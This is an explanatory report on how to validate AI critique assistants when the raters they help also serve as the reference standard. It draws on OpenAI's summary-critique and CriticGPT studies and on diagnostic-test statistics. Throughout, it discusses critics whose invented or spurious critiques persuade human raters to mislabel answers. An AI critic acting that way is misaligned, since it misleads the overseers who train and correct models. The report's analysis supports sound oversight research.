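# How to validate a critique assistant when the raters it helps also define what counts as a flaw

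## How critique assistants are tested, and where the circle lies

A critique assistant, or *critic*, is a language model that points out flaws in an answer so that a person can judge the answer better. The answer, which might be a summary, a piece of code, or a reply to a question, usually comes from a language model too. Each point the critic makes is a *critique*, a written claim that the answer has a specific flaw, such as "The summary leaves out that the narrator is a child." Comments as vague as "The summary is weak" don't count as critiques.

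Developers want critics because they train language models on human judgements, which can miss flaws. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with a high predicted score. Papers call these people labelers, annotators, contractors or trainers; this report calls them all raters. If raters overlook some kind of flaw, the training does nothing to remove it and can even make the problem worse, because answers with well-hidden flaws score higher than answers with obvious ones.

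Raters overlook flaws. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had 475 people from an online pool check the facts in 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models. Although the raters could search the web, their ratings were right only 75.1% of the time on average. For *How2Everything* (2026), a project on step-by-step instructions, annotators had to list the critical failures in a procedure. In early pilots, many missed indisputable failures because the text read smoothly, and others flagged every departure from the reference procedure. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to catch.

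An *assisted rater* sees the critic's critiques while judging an answer, and an *unaided rater* doesn't. To show that the assisted rater does better, a study needs a *reference standard*, which is whatever it treats as the truth about which flaws an answer has. A critique is *valid* if the flaw it claims is real and *spurious* if it isn't. *Recall* is the share of the real flaws that a rater or critic finds, and *precision* is the share of the claimed flaws that are real. For a computer program, a failed test can sometimes show that a flaw is real. For a summary of a short story, the reference standard usually has to come from more raters, even though the critic was built because raters overlook flaws.

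### The summary experiment of 2022

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) shows the design most clearly. The OpenAI experiment used models that are now several generations old. The team trained a model on examples from hired raters to write and criticise topic-based summaries, each a paragraph on one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story.

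In the experiment, each rater received a passage (very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words), a question about it and a summary that answered the question. The researchers told raters to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could think of, and to read only as much of the passage as this required. The model wrote some of the summaries. A rater wrote others in good faith, and also wrote deliberately misleading versions with a flaw that was hard to detect. Raters judged all three kinds with and without assistance, and the researchers assigned a different rater to each of the six conditions.

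An assisted rater saw up to eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed. They appeared in order of how helpful the model estimated each one to be, with the estimate shown alongside. Clicking a "use" button copied a critique into the rater's own list, where the rater could edit it.

Assisted raters listed about 50% more critiques than unaided raters. On the model's summaries, unaided raters found something to criticise in 54% of cases and assisted raters in 78%, and the average score fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Raters used the button to add most of the critiques in the assisted lists, and edited only 15.3% of those. Reports of minor flaws and omissions increased the most, but raters also reported more major and critical flaws and somewhat more inaccuracies. In an earlier trial, raters produced 0.74 critiques per answer with no assistance, 1.06 with four model critiques on the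 screen and 1.31 with eight. They spent about six minutes on the task in each condition.

### Flaws found, or raters persuaded

The experiment counted the critiques that a rater accepted, without separating valid ones from spurious ones. When that count rises from 0.74 to 1.31, the extra 0.57 could be real flaws that the rater would have missed, complaints that merely sounded right, or any mixture of the two.

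The other results fit both readings just as well. Raters will mark a summary down whether they have found a real flaw or a critique has misled them into seeing one. Going from four critiques to eight gives them more chances to notice real flaws, but also more chances to be misled. Raters with eight critiques to read needed no extra time, perhaps because the critiques spared them the search for flaws, or perhaps because they weren't checking each critique against the passage.

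Saunders and colleagues named this difficulty as a possible confounder. They tried to get around it with the misleading summaries, each of which contained a *planted flaw*, one that someone inserts on purpose so that the researchers know in advance it is there. They had nothing comparable for ordinary summaries. "Lack of ground truth" is first on their list of limitations, and under it they concede that "misleading critiques of good outputs may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor outputs".

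According to the same passage, two raters agreed about 75% of the time when ranking critiques by helpfulness, no more often than when ranking the summaries themselves. The case for critics depends on the assumption that a critique is easier to judge than the answer it criticises. The figure doesn't support that assumption, but it doesn't refute it either, because ranking critiques is a different task from deciding whether one is valid.

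An earlier, stricter test in the project had weaker results. Raters chose the better of two answers, and the researchers treated the pooled verdict of five unaided raters as the ground truth. Human-written critiques made a single rater more accurate by a statistically significant margin, but model-written critiques produced a small gain that could have been noise. The researchers dropped this set-up because it required far more labelling. They then switched to counting critiques, partly because they expected assistance to show an effect most easily on that task.

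Studies with an answer key suggest that persuasion is common. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions with known answers. In one condition, the raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. The accuracy of three-person committees barely changed overall, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet alone got wrong. In another condition, Google's Gemini split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini alone got wrong.

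These aids were not critiques, and Shi and colleagues present the figures as comparisons between conditions, without claiming to have isolated the causal effect of assistance. Still, one would expect this pattern if raters were deferring to the model, and the researchers could see it only because they had the answers. Without the answers, the Gemini condition would have looked like a modest success or as if it had made little difference.

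Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too heavily on an AI fact-checker when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence led to more appropriate trust. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators with a more favourable view of AI left more of its wrong suggestions uncorrected. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about a problem the critic made up. A feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique can also influence which issues a human supervisor pays attention to at all.

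Some of the extra critiques from 2022 were surely real, but the headline count doesn't show how many, so we can't conclude from it that most were spurious.

### Three places where the circle closes

Validating a critique assistant is circular because it relies on the judgement of the same people whose shortcomings the assistant is meant to address. This circularity can arise at three separate points, and studies differ in which of them they avoid, so each needs a name.

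The *circle of definition* arises when raters decide what counts as a flaw. Without an answer key, a summary's flaws are whatever the raters accept as flaws. In the data from Saunders and colleagues, a summary counted as free of flaws if and only if the rater had given no critique of it. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of flaw that all the people behind a reference standard tend to miss. If they would fail to recognise it even after someone pointed it out, a critic that reports it earns no credit and may seem to be inventing problems. The raters' errors therefore directly affect the critic's score, and can lower a good critic's score as easily as they can raise a bad one's. Saunders and colleagues note that the damage is worst when raters make systematic errors rather than occasional, independent ones.

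For matters of taste, the raters' opinion seems to settle whether a flaw exists. If readers find a summary dull, it is dull. That is a reason to keep these flaws apart from the rest, because a whole group of raters can be wrong about something like whether a summary contradicts its passage.

The *circle of training* occurs when a critic learns what to write from the labels of the raters it will assist. The 2022 training set contained 15,277 critique examples and 41,724 judgements of whether a critique was valid and helpful, and the researchers acknowledge that the critic learned from the same pool of raters it later assisted. They describe this as using the model to bootstrap the raters into being more careful, which is fair if the raters' considered judgement is sound. The model also ordered the critiques by its prediction of what a rater would call valid and helpful, so the top of the list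 held the critiques that raters were most likely to accept. This ordering filters out bad critiques when raters judge well, but it also shows them more of any kind of complaint they are too ready to accept.

The *circle of grading* arises when members of the same pool grade the finished critiques. The standard example is CriticGPT, a code critic that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built on GPT-4 and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The circle of training was already present, and it was tighter than in 2022. Contractors ranked several critiques of the same code, a reward model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

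For the test on naturally occurring bugs, the researchers took ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down while pointing out a clear problem. Contractors then compared four critiques of each answer side by side, with the earlier rater's description of the bug in front of them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 62.8% of comparisons. (The 63% in OpenAI's announcement is a different result, for CriticGPT against critiques from ChatGPT.)

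The researchers sensibly kept graders from knowing who or what had written a critique, and nobody graded their own work. But the graders and the human critics came from the same pool of contractors, and blinding doesn't correct for knowledge the whole pool lacks. McAleese and colleagues attribute part of the humans' poor performance to missing domain knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries. A grader from the same pool will often lack the same knowledge, and so can't tell whether a confident remark about that library is true. Writer and grader would have *correlated errors*, meaning that they go wrong on the same items more often than chance would produce.

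The circle of definition is present as well, because the test set held only bugs that a rater had already caught.

The researchers acknowledge these problems when they explain why they also paid contractors to plant bugs. They write that style affects preference rates and may lead them to overstate a model's performance, and that contractors may struggle to check a critique that makes an obscure claim. Their agreement figures support this. Contractors agreed well on whether a critique mentioned a bug described to them beforehand, but less on whether it contained an invented problem. That second judgment is the one needed to tell whether a critique found a real flaw or only persuaded the rater.

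### The same design in 2025 and 2026

CriticGPT has also been superseded. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe its successor at OpenAI in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, and say the earlier research dealt with simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical deployment. The new reviewer can search a whole code base and run programs, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external code submissions a day.

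The evidence from deployment still consists largely of acceptance counts. Programmers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to comments are positive. A code change is stronger evidence than a click because it takes some work, though Codex, OpenAI's coding model, often helps with it. But the people who accept the comments are the same people the reviewer assists. In a separate test of recall, the reviewer had to find issues that people had already identified. Trębacz and colleagues point out that this test can't show whether any new findings are correct without further human input.

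*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and better-controlled experiment on open-ended text, in which randomly chosen peer reviewers at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, received AI feedback. The system flagged vague comments, unprofessional remarks and questions that the submitted paper already answered. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group, and adopted more than 12,222 suggestions. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the updated reviews clearer and more informative.

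Randomisation provides strong evidence that the feedback caused many of the edits, but not that the suggestions were right. How well people's judgements can show that depends on the kind of suggestion. If a fellow researcher finds a comment clearer, it probably is clearer. But "the paper already answers your question" is a claim about the paper, and it may be false even if the reviewer accepts it.

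Critiques of fiction are even harder to test. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), three annotators judged each of 1,920 pieces of model-written feedback on stories, scoring correctness among other qualities. Here too, the annotators' opinion is the standard for whether feedback is correct.

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of the recent examples. It tests critics that flag errors in the step-by-step records of AI agents that handle customer requests or write code. Three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, read every flagged step and its critique. They judged whether the critic had the right location and good reasoning, had the right location but poor reasoning, or should not have flagged the step. The strongest critic had the location right in about 88% of cases and the reasoning right in about 65%. The critics were off-the-shelf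 models that had not learned from these annotators, so training did not make the test circular.

The definition of a flaw is still circular. Annotators could see the critique when they ruled, and they looked only at records in which some critic had flagged an error, so they never saw a record whose flaws every critic missed. Pisupati and colleagues say this choice favours precision over recall. The annotators agreed well on the 15 records that all three labelled (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That shows the rulings are repeatable, but three people who read the same plausible critique may agree because it is plausible, whether or not it is correct.

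Two of the recent studies avoid most of this problem. Jain and colleagues scored their raters against *gold labels*, reference labels that people make with more effort than ordinary ratings. These came from "high quality human raters", who are also fallible but were separate from the raters being tested. Shi and colleagues used only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and backed by experts or a curated answer key. To do this, both teams had to ask narrow questions. Jain and colleagues had people check single sentences instead of whole responses because good gold labels were easier to collect that way. A critic of summaries has to identify everything wrong with a text, and no answer key for that exists until somebody has looked for the flaws.

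## What an error-prone reference does to a critic's score

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 summaries are flawed. To keep the counting simple, each flawed summary has exactly one flaw, and a rater or critic either flags a summary or passes it. Unaided raters flag 60% of the flawed summaries and 5% of the sound ones, which gives 120 correct flags and 40 false alarms. The example shows what happens to a critic's score when a study treats those 160 flags as its reference standard.

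A perfect critic flags all 200 flawed summaries and nothing else. The raters flagged only 120 of them, so the study counts the critic's other 80 flags as spurious and reports a precision of 60%. The raters also wrongly flagged 40 sound summaries. The critic correctly passes these, so it matches only 120 of the raters' 160 flags, and its reported recall is 75%.

A critic that copies the raters' flags exactly scores 100% on measured precision and recall, although only 120 of its 160 flags are right (a true precision of 75%) and it misses 80 of the 200 flaws (a true recall of 60%). It therefore scores higher than a critic that makes no mistakes, even though it gives the raters no new information.

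The perfect critic's measured precision equals the raters' recall, because each flaw the raters miss counts as a false alarm when the critic reports it. Its measured recall equals the raters' precision, because each of their false alarms counts as a flaw the critic missed. A developer who saw the 60% might well train the critic to be more cautious, which would make it worse.

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, note that a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct. According to Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, comparing a new device with the existing standard is especially problematic when the device is supposed to improve greatly on that standard. This applies to critics, which are supposed to improve greatly on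 raters' unaided judgments.

### Independent and correlated errors

A second reviewer, the critic, is exactly as accurate as the raters but errs on different summaries. It flags 120 flawed summaries and 40 sound ones. Its errors are *independent given the truth*, meaning that knowing which flawed summaries the raters caught doesn't help predict which ones the critic caught, and the same is true of false alarms among the sound ones. The raters therefore flagged 72 (60%) of its 120 correct catches and 2 (5%) of its 40 false alarms, so they agree with 74 of its 160 flags.

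| Critic | True precision | True recall | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| As accurate as the raters, independent errors | 75% | 60% | 46% | 46% |
| Copy of the raters | 75% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The independent critic scores 46% and the copy scores 100%, even though they are equally accurate. The independent critic is also much more useful. It raises 38 new false alarms for the raters to reject, but it catches 48 flaws that they missed, while the copy catches none of them.

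An imperfect reference can therefore raise or lower a score. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that the direction depends on whether the test and the reference tend to err on the same patients. They cite a study that compared chest CT scans for COVID-19 with a single laboratory test, which can miss the disease in its early stages. CT had a measured specificity of only 25%, meaning it cleared a quarter of the patients the laboratory test had cleared. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been infections the laboratory test missed, and the study's researchers acknowledged that the figure might be too low.

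A critic that learned from the raters' labels is likely to fall between the independent critic and the copy. How close it comes to the copy depends on why the raters miss 40% of the flaws. If they miss them through lapses of attention, they still flag every kind of flaw more often than not, and a critic trained on enough of these labels can learn the general pattern and become more reliable than any one rater. But if the raters always notice a missing character and never notice a wrong date, the labels train the critic to accept summaries with wrong dates.

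Training on raters' verdicts about critiques, as OpenAI did for its critics, is somewhat safer. A rater who would never have spotted a wrong date may still recognise it once a critique points it out, and the critic then gets rewarded for the catch. Training still misses flaws that raters reject even after reading about them. A language model may also know things from its earlier training that the raters don't, which makes its errors less like theirs. All of this is inferred from how training works, so it indicates the direction of the bias but not its size.

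A critic can also make the same errors as the raters without being trained on their labels. A contradiction between two distant paragraphs is hard for everyone to find, so two independent judges will both tend to miss it.

### What the gain from assistance can hide

So far the critic has worked alone. Studies of assisted raters often report something else, namely how many more flaws raters list when they can see the critiques. Count only the critiques that make a point the unaided raters had not raised. Per 100 answers, let *V* be the number of these that are valid and *I* the number that are spurious. Raters accept a valid critique with probability *b* and a spurious one with probability *a*. If they keep listing everything they would have found on their own, then

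gain per 100 answers = *bV* + *aI*

Suppose raters accept 90% of valid critiques and 30% of spurious ones. A critic that shows 20 valid and 60 spurious critiques produces a gain of 18 + 18 = 36. A critic that shows 40 valid critiques and no spurious ones also produces a gain of 36. Half of the first critic's gain comes from false claims, but readers of a study that reports only the gain can't tell the two critics apart.

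In OpenAI's 2022 trial with eight critiques per summary, the gain was 57 per 100 answers, and there is even more room for spurious critiques to explain it. At the same assumed acceptance rates, that gain could come from either about 63 valid critiques per 100 answers and no spurious ones, or 190 spurious critiques and no valid ones. Even the second case is possible, because raters saw up to 800 critiques per 100 answers.

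The gain can also grow while the critic gets no better at finding flaws. If training makes its spurious critiques more convincing and raters accept 60% of them instead of 30%, the critic with 20 valid and 60 spurious critiques produces a gain of 54. But the gain can understate what a good critic has found when the flaws are in a shared blind spot, because *b* is low for those flaws.

### Correcting for known rater error

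If a study knows how often its raters err, it can correct for their errors. The share of summaries that raters flag has two parts, the flaws they catch and their false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

*Sensitivity* is the medical name for recall, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of sound summaries that raters flag. Solving for the true rate gives

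true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This adjustment goes back to Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. In the running example, raters flag 160 of 1,000 summaries, an observed rate of 0.16. The formula gives (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20, the true share of flawed summaries, but it doesn't identify which summaries are flawed.

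The formula can also correct a critic's precision if the critic and the raters err independently given the truth. Raters agreed with 46.25% of the independent critic's flags, so the formula gives (0.4625 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.75, which is the critic's true precision. They agreed with 60% of the perfect critic's flags, which the formula corrects to 100%.

For the copy, the formula gives a precision of 173%, which is obviously wrong. Suppose instead that a critic shares some of the raters' mistakes, so that the raters agree with 96 of its 160 flags, where independent errors would have produced 74 agreements. Its true precision is still 75%, but the corrected figure is now 100%, and readers couldn't tell from that figure alone that it is wrong.

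The same algebra distinguishes the two critics that each produced a gain of 36. This requires knowing how many new critiques the raters saw and how often they accept valid and spurious ones. The first critic showed 80 and raters accepted 45% of them, so the valid share is (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 25%, or 20 critiques. The second showed 40 and raters accepted 90%, so its valid share is 100%.

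### Where the error rates come from

The correction depends on accurate error rates. If researchers believed that the raters' false-positive rate was 10% when it was 5%, they would conclude that 12% of the summaries were flawed instead of 20%. Omurtag and Fenton show the same dependence with real data. In a study at two Brooklyn emergency departments, specialists read recordings of brain activity without any patient information, and the researchers compared these readings with earlier ones made with full access to it. After an adjustment for disagreement among specialists, the estimated specificity of the blinded readings is 64% if the earlier readings were a perfect standard. With the same recordings, it is 81% if the earlier readings correctly classified 90% of abnormal cases and 98% of normal ones.

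To learn that raters catch 60% of flaws, someone has to know what the flaws are. If the raters' own labels serve as the answer key, their sensitivity comes out as 100% and their false-positive rate as zero, and the correction changes nothing. Both rates therefore have to be estimated against a better reference, and showing that this reference is better raises the same problem again.

Even the rater with the most authority can be an error-prone reference. Walter and Irwig give the example of assuming that a senior clinician always diagnoses accurately, at least compared with junior students. They point out that this assumption clearly biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

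Checking the raters against a better reference does help, because that reference only has to cover a sample and each item in it can get far more care than an ordinary rating. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the uncertainty that remains. The paper first uses human labels to estimate AI judges' error rates, then extends the method to human labels that contain errors. Collecting more ordinary ratings makes the observed rate more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the raters' error rates. The correction divides by the difference between the raters' sensitivity and their false-positive rate, so when the two are close, it magnifies every uncertainty in the estimate. If the raters' reliability is unknown, one label per answer generally can't determine the true rate without further assumptions.

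Choi and colleagues also tested AI judges on multiple-choice questions with answer keys. They examined when calibrating a judge, by measuring its error rates and correcting its verdicts, takes fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers by hand. Even under idealised conditions, calibration took fewer labels for only 6 of 56 pairings of models on text questions and for none on questions with images. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time when it judged answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet calibrating it would have taken about four times as many human labels as direct checking. A judge that accepts nearly everything can look accurate when most answers are correct, and raters who accept nearly every critique from a good critic would look accurate for the same reason.

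### Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

*Latent class models* try to do without the better reference. They treat the truth about each item as a hidden, or latent, category and infer it from the pattern of agreement among several judges. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the version that later work on human labelling adopted. They were studying errors in patient records, and their model estimates each observer's error rates even when the patient's true response isn't available.

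The procedure starts with a rough guess about each item, such as the majority verdict. It then estimates each judge's error rates, assuming that guess is right, and uses those rates to revise the guess, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. In the running example, this would give a probability that each summary is flawed, and a sensitivity and false-positive rate for each rater.

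Agreement carries information here because of one assumption, that judges err independently given the truth. The chance that two judges both flag a summary is then

true rate × *s*₁ × *s*₂ + (1 − true rate) × *f*₁ × *f*₂

where *s* is each judge's sensitivity and *f* each judge's false-positive rate. Two independent raters from the example would both flag 74 summaries. If their flags had nothing to do with real flaws, two raters who each flag 16% of the summaries would coincide on only about 26. The model attributes the surplus to real flaws.

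Two judges' verdicts on one set of summaries supply three independent numbers, which is too few to solve for the five unknowns: the share of flawed summaries, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates. Adding a third judge gives seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. Hui and Walter's alternative is to apply the same two tests to two populations with different disease rates. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, this gives six independent numbers and six unknowns.

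They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The model estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% in a separate group of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. The model's estimates were close even though it had no answer key, but this comparison covered only missed cases, not false alarms.

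For critics, the two populations might be summaries from a weak model and from a strong one. But a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be subtler, as OpenAI has said of ChatGPT, so raters will probably catch a smaller share of them. The calculation would then no longer hold, because the raters' sensitivity would differ between the two groups.

### When agreement comes from shared mistakes

These models depend on the independence assumption, which Hui and Walter consider reasonable when the tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two people who check the same summary against the same passage don't have unrelated bases for their judgments.

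Suppose 120 of the 200 flaws in the running example are obvious and 80 are well hidden, and three raters all catch every obvious flaw and never a hidden one. Each rater still has a true recall of 60%. But all three flag the same 120 flawed summaries and treat the 80 with hidden flaws like sound ones. A latent class model would therefore estimate that about 120 summaries are flawed and that each rater catches nearly all of them, because its estimate of their accuracy covers only the flaws they can see. Adding more raters who miss the same flaws would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

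Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, shows that this optimism is common. Under widely applicable conditions, the model constructs the hidden category that minimizes the judges' error rates, which may not be the category researchers care about. In one of his examples, which used three hearing tests on 666 people, the first test's false-positive rate was 12.9% according to the model but 40.1% by the gold standard.

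His survey example is closer to human judgement. Researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three differently worded questions and checked the answers against the registrar's records. For the question about their worst grade, the model estimated that 1.2% of people who had received a D or an F failed to report it. The figure from the records was 25%. People who forget or conceal a bad grade tend to do so on more than one question, and the model counted their consistent answers as accurate.

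Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived the three-test estimates explicitly and concluded that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. They say that researchers must justify their assumptions about dependence, partly with a clear clinical definition of the disease. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, add that all the tests must address the same underlying disease state. For critics, this means that raters and critic must agree about what a flaw is, so the circularity in defining flaws reappears in the statistical model. If raters look for factual errors and the critic also reports poor emphasis, the model's hidden category could represent factual errors, poor emphasis or a blend of the two.

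Statisticians have tried to relax the assumption. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) point out that Dawid and Skene's model allows for differences between raters but misses features of real rating data. They add effects for individual items, including difficulty, which addresses one source of shared errors. Other models explicitly include the dependence between judges. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), classical methods need at least four tests to fit these models. That many tests are not always feasible, so the paper uses a Bayesian approach.

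The choice among these models is hard to settle from the data. In a review of 209 articles, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, report that models with different assumptions about dependence have produced different accuracy estimates while each still fitted the data well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the estimated accuracy is right. (The review also covers discrepant analysis, which rechecks only the items on which a new test and the old reference disagree, and says that researchers typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates.)

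In the simulations in *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016), however, ignoring dependence generally caused little bias, even when a background factor had a moderate effect on both tests. An unaided rater and a critic that never trained on raters' labels might be in a similar position, with only the difficulty of the summaries connecting their errors, but an assisted rater is not.

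### Why an assisted rater can't be an independent judge

An unaided rater flags 5% of the sound summaries. Suppose the critic writes a spurious critique of one of them, and an assisted rater accepts such critiques 30% of the time. The chance that this rater flags the summary, either from their own reading or because of the critique, is 1 − (0.95 × 0.70), or 33.5%. If the critic writes no critique, the chance remains 5%. Independence requires these two chances to be equal, because the summary is sound in both cases.

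The critic also influences the rater's verdicts on flawed summaries. If raters accept 90% of valid critiques, an assisted rater flags 96% of the flawed summaries that the critic correctly criticised and 60% of those it passed. A latent class model that includes the critic and the assisted rater as two judges would count the critic's influence on the rater as agreement between them.

Leaving the critic out of the model and using only several assisted raters doesn't solve the problem, because they have all read the same critique. Two unaided raters will both flag a given sound summary 0.25% of the time. Two assisted raters who see the same spurious critique will both flag it about 11% of the time, even if they work separately. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found that when two observers make dependent errors, these models overestimate their accuracy and underestimate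 that of a third, independent observer. With two assisted raters and one unaided rater, the model could therefore rate the unaided rater as the least reliable, even though that rater never saw the misleading critique.

Radiologists have names for both parts of this problem. Pavlou and colleagues describe *diagnostic review bias*, in which a positive result on the new test leads the reader of the reference scan to search it more carefully for disease. *Incorporation bias* arises when the new test's result forms part of the reference standard. In their example, a study of scans for faulty brain shunts used the surgeons' decision to operate as the reference standard. The surgeons had looked at those same scans before deciding, which makes the scans look more accurate than they are.

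A critique assistant is meant to influence raters. Developers want raters to reread the passage more closely after seeing a critique, and when a valid critique changes a rater's verdict, the new verdict is an improvement. An assisted verdict can therefore be better than an unaided one, but it can't be used as independent evidence about the critic that influenced it.

A study can keep some verdicts independent by collecting them before anyone sees a critique, or from people who never see one. Those verdicts can show whether someone else found the same flaw unprompted. If nobody did, the critique may be spurious, or it may identify a real flaw that people missed, which is what the critic is for. Someone has to read the critique to find out which.

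## Planted flaws as a known answer

Nobody has to judge from a critique whether a planted flaw exists, because the person who planted it already knows. An author edits a sound answer, or writes a new one, so that it contains a hidden flaw, and records the flaw, usually as the critique an ideal reader would give. Other people then look for flaws in the answer without being told what the author did, some with the critic's help and some without. Someone compares their critiques with the author's record and counts how often each group found the flaw.

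The result is each group's recall on planted flaws. Someone must still judge whether a critique describes a recorded flaw, but that is much easier than judging whether a flaw exists at all.

Planting flaws can also expose problems that most reviewers miss. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. A reference standard based on what most of those reviewers reported would have omitted the flaw.

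### The intended-flaw check of 2022

Saunders and colleagues asked raters to write misleading summaries with flaws that were severe and hard to detect. They suggested accuracy flaws, which contradict something implied or hard to find in the passage, and coverage flaws, which leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook. Each rater then wrote a description of the flaw, called the *intended critique*, usually just one per summary.

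After other raters criticised the summaries, the authors checked whether anyone had found the intended flaw and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid. The margins in the table are one standard error.

| | Unaided raters | Assisted raters |
|---|---|---|
| How often raters found the intended flaw | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Share of critiques the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
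| Valid critiques per summary beyond the intended flaw | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The first row is the best evidence in the paper that the critic helped people find real flaws. If the two groups' errors are independent, the 18-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone would rarely produce it. Persuasion can't easily explain it either, because a rater who accepted every plausible critique would find more intended flaws only if the critic had found them first. Even with help, though, raters missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

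The share of valid critiques barely changed, whereas it would have fallen sharply if most of the extra critiques had been spurious. But when a list gets longer and the valid share stays the same, the number of spurious critiques also rises. Dividing the number of valid critiques per summary by the valid share gives a total of about 0.85 critiques per summary without assistance and 1.35 with it. Of the 0.50 extra critiques, about 0.34 were valid and 0.16 were not, so roughly a third of the gain on these summaries was spurious by the authors' own judgement.

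The last row matters most, because a critic's purpose is to find flaws that nobody has specified. The difference is only 0.06 critiques per summary, with a standard error of about 0.08, so the data are compatible with no gain or with assisted raters finding twice as many such flaws. Most of the extra valid critiques, about 0.28 of the 0.34, concerned the flaw the author had already recorded. This is more a weak test than a negative result, because the authors set out to hide one severe flaw in each summary and there may have been little else to find.

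All the verdicts on validity came from people in the same pool as the raters, so every row except the first still depends on that pool's own idea of a flaw. Each author had written both an honest and a misleading summary of the passage, and so probably knew it better than raters who were told to read only as much as they needed. But a valid critique beyond the intended flaw points out a mistake the author made without noticing, and an author who made it because of a blind spot may well reject the critique for the same reason.

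The check also covers a different range of flaws from the main experiment, where assistance mostly increased reports of minor flaws and omissions. The people who wrote the misleading summaries were trying to plant severe flaws.

### Tampering with code

McAleese and colleagues used planted flaws to train and test CriticGPT. In a process they call *tampering*, contractors added a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In the paper's example, the tampered function creates several references to a single list instead of several separate lists, so changing one changes them all. The contractor's description then serves as the *reference bug* for judging critiques.

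Contractors also had to test each bug against a critic, and make the bug trickier if the critic caught it in all three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find.

This check lowers the critic's measured recall because it selects bugs that a critic sometimes misses, and no similar filter selected bugs that human reviewers miss. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example, so careless reviewing is unlikely to explain the result.

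Tampering might leave traces that make a bug easy to spot. To test this, the researchers trained other models to distinguish tampered from untampered code. Small models did poorly, and performance improved steadily with size. This rules out obvious traces, but the larger models could have been recognising either the bugs themselves or subtle signs of editing.

Reference bugs made human judgements more consistent. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique caught the reference bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks (trivial complaints). They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT code, but agreed significantly more when it was tampered code with a reference bug. Critics trained without tampered code did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent rankings had produced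 a worse reward model.

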